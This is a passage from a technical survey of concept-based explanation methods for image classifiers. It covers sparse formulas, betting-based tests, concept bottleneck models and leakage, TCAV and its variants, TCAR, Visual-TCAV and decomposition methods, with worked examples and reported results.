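Questioning ends when no remaining question would add much information. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023) describes another rule, under which questioning ends when the entropy of the class falls below a chosen threshold or the number of questions reaches a limit.

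Only the first question is the same for every image, so the rest of the sequence is a local explanation. The prediction depends only on the answers, so the sequence explains this classifier completely, but it does not explain any other classifier. The prediction can be accurate only if the vocabulary contains enough to identify the class.

### Reproducing a classifier's answers with a short formula

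To explain a classifier that already exists, the calculation must use its answers. Sparse logistic regression, which also produced the golf-course formula, does this for all the concepts at once. For each class it finds coefficients *w* that minimise

error in reproducing the classifier's answers + λ Σ |*w*|.

A larger λ gives a shorter formula. Unlike mutual information, a coefficient has a sign, and it measures what a concept contributes when the other concepts stay fixed. For the classifier that relies on beds, "bed" would get a large coefficient and "pillow" a coefficient near zero. When two concepts are almost interchangeable, chance differences in the images can determine which one keeps a large coefficient.

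*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of a classifier's output such formulas can reproduce. The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, and the probe images came from ADE20K. The vocabulary was the 112 objects and parts that appeared in at least 150 of the images used to fit the formulas. Part of any mismatch comes from using images unlike the training data, so the researchers also estimated a ceiling for the formulas. They did this by fitting a linear layer on the same images to predict the network's answers from its own activations.

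For the choice between indoor and outdoor scenes, six concepts were enough to match 95.7% of the network's answers, with a ceiling of 97.7%. In order of importance, they were sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling. When the network had to choose among 16 groups of scenes, the formulas matched only 46.2% of its answers, with a ceiling of 78.0%. The results varied greatly between groups:

| Scene group | Network's answers that the formula matched | Concepts with the largest coefficients, positive or negative |
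|---|---|---|
| Home or hotel | 99.0% | bed, sky, sink, person, tree |
| Commercial buildings or towns | 93.5% | building, skyscraper, wall, floor, sidewalk |
| Forest, field or jungle | 40.2% | wall, floor, building, tree, road |
| Workplace | 14.2% | sky, tree, bed, building |
| Indoor transport | 0.0% | sky, tree, seat |
| Indoor sports or leisure | 0.0% | sky |

The formula matched none of the network's answers for seven of the 16 groups. Its coefficients for these groups still look sensible; for example, sky counts against an indoor sports hall. Someone who saw only the list of concepts would have no reason to suspect that the formula never predicts a sports hall when the network does. This kind of ranking therefore needs to be reported with its match rate.

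Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the uneven results may come from ADE20K, which has many more images of homes than of some other scenes. *UFO* (2023) reports a result consistent with this explanation. ELUDE and a related method, which was limited to eight concepts, chose similar concepts mainly for scene groups that were common in the probe dataset.

ELUDE also adds a small number of unlabelled features from the network's activations to account for the predictions that the concept formulas don't explain. The concept formulas have to be fitted first, because otherwise the activations could reproduce the network's predictions on their own and the concepts would get no weight. Eight extra features completed the explanation for the 16 groups. The images that most strongly activated these features suggested missing concepts such as bowling alleys and castle-like buildings.

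### Testing concepts by betting

Some differences between concepts in a ranking will be due to chance. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, address this with statistical tests on the output of a fixed classifier. They use models such as CLIP, and they measure the amount of a concept in an image by the similarity between the model's lists of numbers for the image and for the concept's name. They define three ways in which a concept can be unimportant:

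- Over all images, the classifier's score for the class is independent of the concept.
- Over all images, the score is independent of the concept once the amounts of all the other tested concepts are known.
- For one image, adding the concept to a set of known concepts does not change the distribution of scores.

For example, a dog classifier's score may be associated with "stick", because dogs often carry sticks, but be independent of "stick" once we know whether the image contains "tail" and "paws".

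Each test works like a game in which a gambler bets against independence, starting with a wealth of 1. For the first kind of test, a round takes two images and records the class score and the amount of the concept for each. It then makes two false records by exchanging the concept amounts. If score and concept are independent, nobody can tell the real records from the false ones better than by guessing. The gambler uses earlier rounds to decide what a real record looks like, then wins if the new real records fit that pattern better than the false ones do. After round *t* the wealth is

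*K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *v*ₜ*κ*ₜ),

where *v*ₜ is the share of wealth at stake and *κ*ₜ is the payoff, both between −1 and 1. Under independence the expected payoff is zero, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the test therefore rejects independence when the wealth reaches 20.

The number of rounds before rejection determines the ranking. A gambler who gains 10% per round reaches 20 after 32 rounds, and one who gains 2% needs 152, so the first gambler's concept ranks higher. In the experiments, stronger associations led to earlier rejection, although Teneggi and Sulam describe guarantees about the rejection times as an open question.

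Testing more concepts produces more false discoveries. If 20 concepts are all irrelevant, testing each at a 5% error rate gives one false discovery on average. The method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries, by raising the wealth a concept needs to count as important. With 20 concepts, the first must reach 20/0.05 = 400, the second 200 and the third 133. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) controls the same rate with artificial copies of the concepts, called knockoffs.

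In the second kind of test, each false record replaces the concept's real amount with a value drawn from its likely range given the other concepts. This requires a good estimate of how the concepts vary together. The test also accounts only for concepts on the list, so an unlisted concept can still make a listed one look important.

Teneggi and Sulam compared the rankings across eight vision-language models on photographs of animals. For each of the ten species that the models classified best, they tested ten attributes common in that species and ten that it lacks. They measured agreement between models on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Average agreement was 0.50 for the first kind of test, 0.46 for the second and 0.36 for rankings from a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which the next part describes.

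They also checked whether the top ten concepts were attributes that the species has. The scores were 0.65, 0.57 and 0.53 in the same order, where 1 is perfect. Ten of the 20 attributes were right, so choosing ten at random would score 0.50 on average, and even the best method was only moderately better than chance. The check measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because it counts absent attributes as wrong even though a classifier could use them, for example by ruling out "zebra" when there are no stripes.

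### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first scores concepts and then predicts the class from these scores alone. The last step is usually linear, so a class's logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the concept scores. The weights for a class give a global ranking of the concepts. For a single image, each concept contributes its weight times its score. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that ranking concepts by their scores alone would be misleading, because a concept can be plainly visible and have no weight.

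Training such a model from scratch requires concept labels for the training images. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model avoids this by freezing an existing network, learning directions in its activations that correspond to concepts, and training a new final layer on the resulting scores. The concept labels can come from a separate dataset such as Broden or from a vision-language model such as CLIP. *VLG-CBM* (2024) describes a typical final layer. It first puts the concept scores on a common scale, so that the weights don't depend on the scores' units, and then penalises large weights so that few concepts remain.

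Usually the new layer is trained on the true labels, not on the original network's predictions. Teneggi and Sulam point out that its weights then reflect the association between concepts and true labels, and that they describe the new linear classifier instead of the original one. In their animal experiment, the accuracies of the two classifiers were 95.1% and 99.5%. Someone who uses the new classifier gets a ranking of the weights it applies, though the concept names attached to those weights may be wrong.

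### Vocabularies written by language models

Many recent bottleneck models get their concepts from a language model. In *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024) ask a language model which visual features help distinguish an object in a photograph. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) collect suggestions for every class and combine them into one vocabulary.

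*Concepts from Representations* (2026) starts from directions in CLIP's activations. A language model proposes names for these directions from descriptions of the highest-scoring images, then rates the names. Its instructions are to favour concepts that are visible, help tell classes apart and do not describe shortcuts such as the background. This keeps the list tidy but removes words that would reveal a classifier's reliance on backgrounds, such as "snow" for the husky and wolf classifier.

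Suggestions from a language model also aren't necessarily the most useful. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared them with general, ready-made vocabularies in four networks and found that the general vocabularies gave accuracies 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher.

The meaning of the descriptions can have little effect on a classifier's accuracy. Zang and colleagues examined systems that classify an image by comparing it with phrases such as "California gull, which has a long, black tail". When they shuffled the descriptions so that each class name came with irrelevant ones, accuracy on nine datasets stayed about the same. It fell sharply when they removed the class names. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) likewise found that random descriptors performed as well as descriptions written by GPT. In both studies accuracy depended mostly on the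 class name, so neither tests a bottleneck model whose vocabulary leaves class names out. They do show that good accuracy is no evidence that a system recognises the features in the descriptions, such as the gull's tail.

### Information that leaks through concept scores

In a bottleneck model, a concept score can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose a model has to distinguish zebras from tigers and has a score for "striped". All the animals have stripes, so knowing that an animal is striped doesn't help to classify it. But if the score is 0.95 for zebras and 0.80 for tigers, the final layer can separate them perfectly. "Striped" would then rank first, even though its weight doesn't reflect whether an animal is striped.

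This is information leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures it for each concept as

max(0, [I(*ĉ*; *Y*) − I(*c*; *Y*)] / H(*Y*)),

where *c* is the true presence of the concept and *ĉ* is the model's score. With equal numbers of zebras and tigers, the example gives (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. A similar measure compares pairs of scores, since the score for one concept may also carry information about another.

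*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage for four designs, each trained once. Average leakage about the class was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model, and 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer representations of each concept. The fourth design scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low score doesn't mean that a prediction depends on the concepts.

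One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the final layer, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the zebra and tiger example, both scores become 1 and the leak disappears. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalizes information that passes from the image into the scores during training. This reduced leakage even after the researchers had removed many concepts, which normally makes leakage worse because the model still needs the missing information. However, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that confining a prediction to the concept scores can reduce accuracy considerably.

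### Meaningless concepts and high accuracy

Even concepts that mean nothing can support accurate predictions. Suppose a network has two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and a class has the logit 3*a*₁ + *a*₂. If we replace the activations with two arbitrary mixtures, *c*₁ = *a*₁ + *a*₂ and *c*₂ = *a*₁ − *a*₂, the logit becomes 2*c*₁ + *c*₂ and the model loses no accuracy. If someone named the mixtures "grass" and "striped", "grass" would appear twice as important as "striped".

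*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same thing can happen in real networks. If the activations vary in only a limited number of directions, a modest number of random mixtures preserves them, and the final layer can learn to undo the mixing. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random mixtures. Models with concepts from Broden, the knowledge base ConceptNet or a language model did only slightly better than models with the same number of random mixtures.

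The researchers then tested the concept scores directly, on artificial pictures of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture. There were 36 classes, so guessing would give about 3% accuracy. For each source of concept labels, they compared the usual trained final layer with one that applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. The second layer could succeed only if the scores measured the intended concepts.

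| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task's images | Class accuracy, trained layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

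The trained layer was almost perfectly accurate every time, so its accuracy did not reveal that the concept scores were wrong. The study didn't compare rankings, but a layer that predicts the right class from wrong concept scores must have weights that compensate for the errors. A ranking would present those weights as the importance of the named concepts.

The second row of the table shows the effect of learning concepts from images that look different from the task's. The concept scores were 98% accurate on the images that supplied the labels, so the problem appeared only on the task's images. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check that needs no concept labels for the task. They train a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets of images by their activations. The more easily the classifier separated the sets, the less accurate the concept scores were on the task's images, with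 a correlation above 0.9.

For labels from a vision-language model, the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. A 25% rate of random errors did little harm because such errors largely cancel out during training, but systematic errors, such as reporting a boat wherever there is water, do not cancel out. Grounding DINO, an object detector, often failed to find the shapes and textures. The researchers attribute this to its training on natural images, so the 4% figure may be too pessimistic for photographs. Its concept accuracy of 85% is probably high because each picture lacks most of the concepts, so a detector that usually reports them as absent is usually right.

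Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest comparing sources of labels by how strongly the labels' errors correlate with the network's activations. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so it was the best of the three by this measure. Under the correct rule, however, it was by far the worst, and DINOv3 was the best.

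## Rankings from sensitivity inside the network

Calculations based only on labels and predictions can hardly distinguish two concepts that usually occur together. With access to the network's activations, an analyst can test a concept more directly by shifting the activations slightly towards it and measuring whether the logit for a class rises. Kim and colleagues' version of this test, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), works on a trained network without changing it. A TCAV ranking depends both on how the classifier's logit responds and on the pictures the analyst chose to set the direction of the shift.

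### Finding a direction for a concept

To test whether "striped" matters for "zebra", the analyst chooses a layer and records its activations for the striped and random photographs that define the concept. In a convolutional network, TCAV joins the activation maps of all the layer's units into one list for each photograph. A layer with 512 units and 14 × 14 maps gives 100,352 numbers, so each photograph becomes a point in a 100,352-dimensional space.

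A linear classifier then learns to separate the striped photographs from the random ones. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, and classifies a photograph as striped if the total is above a threshold. The points where the total equals the threshold form a flat boundary. The weights form a vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side. The concept activation vector (CAV) is this vector scaled to length 1.

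The linear classifier's accuracy on new pictures indicates whether the layer encodes the concept. In Kim and colleagues' tests, colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and people became easier to separate in later layers. High accuracy doesn't show that the network's prediction of any class depends on the concept.

The researchers also sorted pictures by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because photographs of chief executives show suits and ties. A high TCAV score for "CEO" could therefore result from the clothing in those photographs.

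### From a direction to a score

The gradient of a logit lists how fast the logit would change if each activation in the layer changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the CAV, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the conceptual sensitivity

*S* = (gradient of the logit) · (CAV).

For each image, *S* is the rate at which the class's logit changes as the activations move along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S* is above zero. Sorting concepts by their TCAV scores gives the ranking.

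Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the gradient of the "zebra" logit for one photograph of a zebra is (2, −1). With the CAV (0.6, 0.8), *S* = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of 0.1 along the CAV raises the logit by about 0.04. The table adds three photographs and a second CAV, which could result from training the linear classifier against different random photographs.

| Gradient for the photograph | *S* with CAV (0.6, 0.8) | *S* with CAV (0.4, 0.917) |
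|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| (3, −1) | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| (1, −1) | −0.20 | −0.52 |
| (1, 1) | 1.40 | 1.32 |
| TCAV score | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The two CAVs are only 13 degrees apart, but switching from one to the other changes the sign of one photograph's sensitivity. The score falls from 0.75, which suggests that stripes favour "zebra", to 0.50, which suggests no consistent effect.

The change in score is greatest when the rest of the network is linear, as it usually is after the last hidden layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of the activations. The gradient is then the same for every photograph, so all photographs have the same sensitivity to the concept and the score is either 0 or 1. If the gradient is (2, −1), the score is 1 with the first CAV and 0 with the second.

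### Repeated runs and relative CAVs

A linear classifier will find a boundary even between two sets of random photographs, because in a space with 100,352 dimensions a flat boundary can divide almost any 60 points in any way. To catch meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues train each concept's CAV many times, typically 500, against different batches of random photographs. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect. They halve the significance threshold, a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses.

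In the original experiments, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra" in one layer of the network GoogLeNet, but the test removed it. The correction doesn't account for the number of concepts tested, so a long list can still produce false discoveries. The runs also use the same concept photographs. If the striped photographs all show clothing, every CAV will point partly towards clothing, and the scores may still be perfectly consistent.

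An analyst can also replace the random photographs with examples of related concepts. For "striped", Kim and colleagues used pictures of dots and meshes as the contrast. Many of their published rankings use the resulting vector, called a relative CAV. Relative CAVs help distinguish similar concepts, such as brown and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs point in similar directions.

A relative score compares a concept with another concept, so it can be negative even when the concept favours the class. If a step towards stripes raises the class's logit by 3 and an equal step towards dots raises it by 2, a step from dots towards stripes raises it by 1. The relative CAV for "dotted" against "striped" points the opposite way, so "dotted" gets a negative sensitivity.

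### Directions from averages

The direction that best separates two sets of photographs can differ from the direction in which a concept changes the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) attributes this difference to the linear classifier's use of distractors, signals that are unrelated to the concept but help separate the two sets.

Suppose one activation equals the amount of stripes plus the brightness of the picture, and another equals the brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the amount of stripes, so the best separator has the weights (1, −1). However, adding stripes to a picture changes only the first activation, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). For a class with the gradient (1, 2), each unit of stripes raises the logit by 1, but the separator gives 1 − 2 = −1, or −0.71 after scaling the CAV to length 1. Repeating the training won't correct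 the wrong sign.

The paper's remedy, PatternCAV, follows the concept signal instead of the direction that best separates the two sets of photographs. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average activations of the concept photographs minus those of the random ones. In the example, this gives (1, 0) if both sets are equally bright on average. If the striped photographs are brighter by 0.5, it gives (1.5, 0.5), and brightness is part of the "striped" direction again. Averaging therefore removes distractors that vary within the sets, but not those that differ on average between them.

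FastCAV subtracts the average of all the photographs, concept and random together, from the average of the concept photographs. The result is PatternCAV multiplied by the random photographs' share of the total, so it has the same direction and gives the same TCAV score. Computing averages is also faster than training a logistic regression, and Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, cite an average speed-up of about 46 times.

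### Concepts that are not one direction

Some concepts may have no single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Training requires the network to separate the four classes, but not to put the striped ones, tigers and zebras, on the same side of a flat boundary.

In a layer with two activations, tigers might lie near (0, 0), zebras near (1, 1), lions near (1, 0) and cows near (0, 1). A straight line can separate any one class from the rest, but not tigers and zebras from lions and cows. The striped animals and the plain ones both average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference between the averages is zero and gives no direction, even though the layer clearly distinguishes the two groups.

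Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept as a region of the activation space. They use a kernel, a function that measures how close two points are. The concept's density at a point is that point's average closeness to the concept's examples minus its average closeness to the counterexamples. A support vector classifier, which can work from a subset of the examples, then draws a curved boundary around the region where the concept is mostly present. On new images, these classifiers were substantially more accurate than linear ones, especially in the later layers.

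A curved boundary has no single direction along which to take a derivative, so the score changes as well. The TCAR score is the share of a class's images whose activations lie inside the concept's region. The researchers compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the true share of each class's images that show the concept:

| Task | Correlation of TCAR with the true share | Correlation of TCAV with the true share |
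|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bird species | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR describes the link between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. But the comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR estimates how often the concept is present and TCAV does not. They count TCAV's association of yellow wings with American crows as an error, but a positive sensitivity means only that more yellow would raise the crow logit.

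TCAR doesn't use the logits, so it can't show whether the classifier uses a concept that its activations encode. The classifier that predicts "zebra" from stripes doesn't use the background, but if 90% of the zebras are on savannah and the layer encodes savannah accurately, "savannah" still gets a TCAR score of about 0.9. TCAR is therefore another measure of association, based on the network's activations instead of human labels.

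### Steadier CAVs and unsteady scores

Even when a concept does have a direction, noise is still a problem. Wenkmann and Garreau study how the variability of a CAV changes as the number of random photographs, *N*, grows and the concept photographs stay the same. They measure variability as the sum of the variances of the CAV's weights. For logistic regression, they prove that this sum falls in proportion to 1/*N*, so ten times as many random photographs leave a tenth of the variance. The proof assumes, among other things, that the random photographs surround the average of the concept photographs in every direction and that the CAV converges to a fixed limit.

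The variance of *S* for a single image falls at the same rate. Experiments with 10 to 300 random examples agreed with the theory for several ways of computing CAVs and image classifiers including ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

The variance of TCAV scores, by contrast, stayed roughly constant as *N* grew in most of the experiments. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this largely to borderline images, whose true sensitivity is zero or close to it. If the estimates of *S* scatter evenly around zero, half of them are positive, however narrow the scatter. Using more zebra images doesn't solve the problem, because all the images share one CAV and their errors need not cancel out.

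Schnoor and colleagues analyse the problem with a Gaussian model. For a given image, they assume that the estimate of *S* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ*, the true sensitivity, and variance *σ*²/*N*, where *N* now counts all the photographs used to compute the CAV. The probability that the estimate is positive is

*p* = Φ(√*N* *μ*/*σ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The variance of the image's vote is *p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 0.25. If the rest of the network is linear, this is also the variance of the whole TCAV score.

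| True sensitivity relative to noise, *μ*/*σ* | 100 photographs | 400 photographs | 1,600 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.01 | 0.248 | 0.244 | 0.226 |
| 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.022 | below 0.001 |

In this model, adding photographs eventually brings the variance below 0.25 unless the true sensitivity is exactly zero, which should be rare in a real network. The plateaus in the experiments may therefore partly reflect weak sensitivities, for which the variance falls very slowly. With *μ*/*σ* = 0.01, reducing the variance to 0.022 would take 40,000 photographs.

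Adding only random photographs is also limited because it doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the concept photographs. Schnoor and colleagues show that the variance of PatternCAV is the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as the number of concept photographs grows and one that shrinks as the number of random photographs grows. If a single photograph of either kind has a variance of 1, then 30 of each give 1/30 + 1/30 = 0.067. Raising the number of random photographs to 3,000 only brings this down to 0.034. Wenkmann and Garreau's 1/*N* result excludes the noise from the concept photographs because Wenkmann and Garreau treat those photographs as fixed.

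### Replacing votes with probabilities

The two papers disagree about how to use a limited number of photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing them among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores, which makes the result more stable because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues object that each run then has fewer photographs, which makes its CAV noisier.

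In their Gaussian model, whether averaging several CAVs is better than using one depends on the concept. With 400 photographs, one can train either a single CAV or four CAVs on 100 photographs each. For a neutral concept, with *μ* = 0, averaging the four runs reduces the variance of the vote from 0.25 to 0.063. For a concept with *μ*/*σ* = 0.1, averaging increases the variance from 0.022 to 0.033 and lowers the expected vote from 0.98 to 0.84, so a concept with a real positive effect looks less consistent than it is.

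Schnoor and colleagues propose using all the photographs for one CAV and replacing each image's vote of 0 or 1 with Φ(*αS*). A sensitivity far from zero still counts as nearly 0 or 1, while one close to zero counts as about one half. As *α* grows, the score approaches ordinary TCAV, and as *α* shrinks, it approaches 0.5 for every concept. They recommend two settings:

- *α* = √*N*/*σ* makes the vote equal to the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior opinion about its value.
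- *α* = √(*N*/(*r* − 1))/*σ* makes the expected vote equal to that of an average over *r* runs, with no larger a variance. For a neutral concept, the variance is about a third lower.

The noise differs between images, so in practice the method divides each *S* by its own standard deviation. For PatternCAV, the method can estimate this standard deviation from the activations of the example photographs. Suppose it is 0.3 for the photograph with the gradient (2, −1). The sensitivities 0.40 and −0.12, which had ordinary votes of 1 and 0, then give votes of 0.91 and 0.35 under the first setting, and 0.75 and 0.42 under the second with five runs.

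These results depend on the Gaussian model and on a good estimate of the noise. The guarantee that the variance is no larger assumes that the noise is known exactly.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten species and 40, 160 or 400 example photographs per CAV. They recomputed each CAV 250 times. Ordinary TCAV scores varied most, and the setting that matches an average of runs varied least. For every method, variance fell as the number of photographs increased, unlike in most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments. The class scores generally settled more slowly than the CAVs, however.

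Each version of α-TCAV ranked the concepts in almost the same order as the method it was meant to approximate. Smoothing mainly improves the estimate of how certain a score is, and it seldom changes the order of concepts that are already well separated.

The choice of reference direction had a larger effect. An attribute is more common in some species than in others, so the difference between birds with and without it partly reflects their species. The researchers therefore computed one reference direction from all the birds together and another from differences within each species, and the two could give considerably different scores. More data can also make an analyst more certain of a confounded direction. For some of the smoothed methods, the error measured against the within-species reference rose slightly with more photographs, as the CAV settled on the direction for all the birds together.

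### Significance and the size of an effect

A concept's TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images on which the sensitivity is positive, regardless of its size. A concept that raises the zebra logit by 0.001 per unit step on every zebra image therefore scores 1, and so does one that raises it by 5. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) give the example in *Visual-TCAV* of "grass" and "dimples", which could have identical scores for "golf ball" even if one contributes much more to the prediction. A concept with no effect on any image scores 0, the same as one that always lowers the class's logit.

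The t-test doesn't supply the missing size. Suppose the average score over 500 runs is 0.52 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.1. Then

*t* = (0.52 − 0.50) / (0.1/√500) = 4.5,

which is highly significant, although the concept favours the class in barely more than half of the images. More runs can make an even smaller difference significant. The first setting of α-TCAV has a similar limit. It gives the probability that an effect is positive, and with enough photographs this approaches 1 for any positive effect, however small.

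A concept can also fail the test and still matter a great deal. The classifier described earlier labels both striped animals on grass and plain animals on sand as "zebra". If the "zebra" images are split evenly between the two kinds, more stripes would raise the logit for one half and lower it for the other. The TCAV score is then 0.5, although stripes affect every output.

Kim and colleagues note that a score could use the size of *S* as well as its sign. But the size of *S* only measures how the logit responds to a small change from the image's current activations. Suppose a logit rises by 5 as an activation for stripes goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. In a zebra photograph where the activation is 2, the gradient is zero, so *S* is zero, even though stripes have added 5 to the logit.

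### Measuring contribution and location

Visual-TCAV addresses this with integrated gradients, an existing method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual values. De Santis and colleagues apply it to a layer's activations, with zero as the baseline. In the stripes example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 5 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 2.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the full contribution of 5.

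For a given image, concept and class, the method works as follows:

1. Subtract the average activations of the random photographs from those of the concept photographs, then average the result over all positions. This gives one weight per unit.
2. Multiply each unit's activation map by its weight, add up the maps and set negative values to zero. After rescaling against the example photographs, this concept map shows where the network recognises the concept, on a scale from 0 to 1.
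3. Use integrated gradients to calculate how much each unit at each position contributes to the class's logit. Keep only the positive contributions, and scale them so that they total 1 for the class whose logit has risen most from the baseline, and proportionally less for the others.
4. Multiply the contributions by the unit weights, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and by the concept map, and add up the products.

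Suppose two units at one position contribute 0.6 and 0.4 to "dalmatian". If their weights for "spotted" are 1 and 0.25 and the concept map is 0.9 there, "spotted" gets 0.9 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.63. In a real case, a network misclassified an ox as a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" logit. The concept map helps to check such a result because it shows whether the network located "spotted" on the animal or elsewhere.

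Averaging over many images, typically 200, gives a global ranking. For concepts that appear in only some of a class's images, De Santis and colleagues average over those images alone, such as church interiors for "pews" and exteriors for "steeple". The ranking therefore shows how much a concept contributes when it is present, and a rare concept can rank first. The ranking can't show which concepts count against a class, because the method discards negative contributions.

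In a test with a known answer, described later, these contributions followed the networks' behaviour more closely than TCAV scores did. However, they don't measure how much the logit would fall without the concept. If a unit responds to both spots and fur, the part of its contribution that comes from fur also counts towards "spotted" wherever the concept map is high. Overlapping concepts such as "car" and "wheel" can each receive credit for the same activations, so their contributions can't be added up or used to tell whether the vocabulary leaves out something important.

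De Santis and colleagues tested the method only on convolutional networks. In a vision transformer, the activations for one image patch can carry information from other patches, so a concept map would show the concept's location less reliably.

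## Rankings from splitting up the network's activations

Decomposition methods write the network's activations, or the weights that a class applies to them, as a sum of concept parts plus a remainder. They then rank the parts by how much they affect the class's output. The concepts' contributions are meant to add up to the class's logit.

### Splitting a class's weights into labelled concepts

The last layer is the easiest place to do this, because each logit there is a weighted sum of activations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, split the weights themselves. If a class has the weight vector **w**, the method writes

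**w** = *s*₁**q**₁ + *s*₂**q**₂ + … + *s*ₙ**q**ₙ + **r**,

where each **q** is the vector of a labelled concept, each *s* is a positive coefficient, and **r** is the residual, the part that the concepts can't account for. For a photograph with activations **a**, the logit is then

*s*₁(**q**₁ · **a**) + … + *s*ₙ(**q**ₙ · **a**) + **r** · **a** + a constant.

The coefficients rank the concepts for the class as a whole, and the terms of the second sum rank them for one photograph.

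The vocabulary consisted of 660 objects and parts from Broden. For each one, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise the concept at single positions in the activation maps, then scaled its weights to a standard length. The method adds concepts to the sum one at a time, each time choosing the one that leaves the smallest residual while keeping every coefficient positive. Coefficients must be positive because a negative amount of a concept such as "sofa" is hard to interpret.

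Suppose a layer has three activations and the class "bedroom" has the weights (3, 2, 1). If the vector for "bed" is (1, 0, 0) and the one for "pillow" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the weights equal 1.5 × bed + 2.5 × pillow + (0, 0, 1), where the last term is the residual. For a photograph with activations (2, 1, 4), the logit before the constant is 12, and "bed" contributes 3, "pillow" 5 and the residual 4. Without "pillow" in the vocabulary, the best coefficient for "bed" would be 3, and "bed" and the residual would contribute 6 each, so the contribution of "bed" would double even though the classifier was the same.

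For a photograph that a network classified as "topiary garden", the parts were hedge (21.0%), palm (7.6%), tail (6.6%), brush (5.7%), sculpture (5.2%), sheep (4.5%) and flower (3.4%), with a residual of 46.0%. "Tail" and "sheep" may reflect bushes cut into the shapes of animals. The residual was more than twice as large as the top concept, but it was still below the 65.9% average for a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. For that network, the 660 concepts covered only about a third of what needed explaining. Zhou and colleagues add that even a vast vocabulary might leave a residual, because a network can use visual features that match no natural human concept.

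Some of the named parts were odd. In VGG-16, "airplane" contributed to a correct prediction of "crosswalk", and "sofa" to a correct prediction of "market". The researchers suggest that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons. The concept labels could also be wrong, because these vectors come from linear classifiers and can pick up distractors just as CAVs can. For example, a direction that separates airplanes from other things might also respond to tarmac.

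### Discovering concepts by clustering pieces of images

A vocabulary taken from the network's own activations doesn't depend on what somebody thought to label. ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, builds one for each class:

1. Cut 50 photographs of the class into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per photograph, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size, fill the space around it with grey, and record its activations in a late layer.
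3. Sort the 7,250 segments into 25 clusters with k-means, which assigns each segment to the nearest cluster centre. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs.
4. Give each remaining cluster a TCAV score, using its segments as the examples of the concept.

A cluster shows only that something recurs in the photographs. Asphalt forms a cluster because it appears in nearly every photograph of a police van, but its importance score was low, while the word "Police" scored high.

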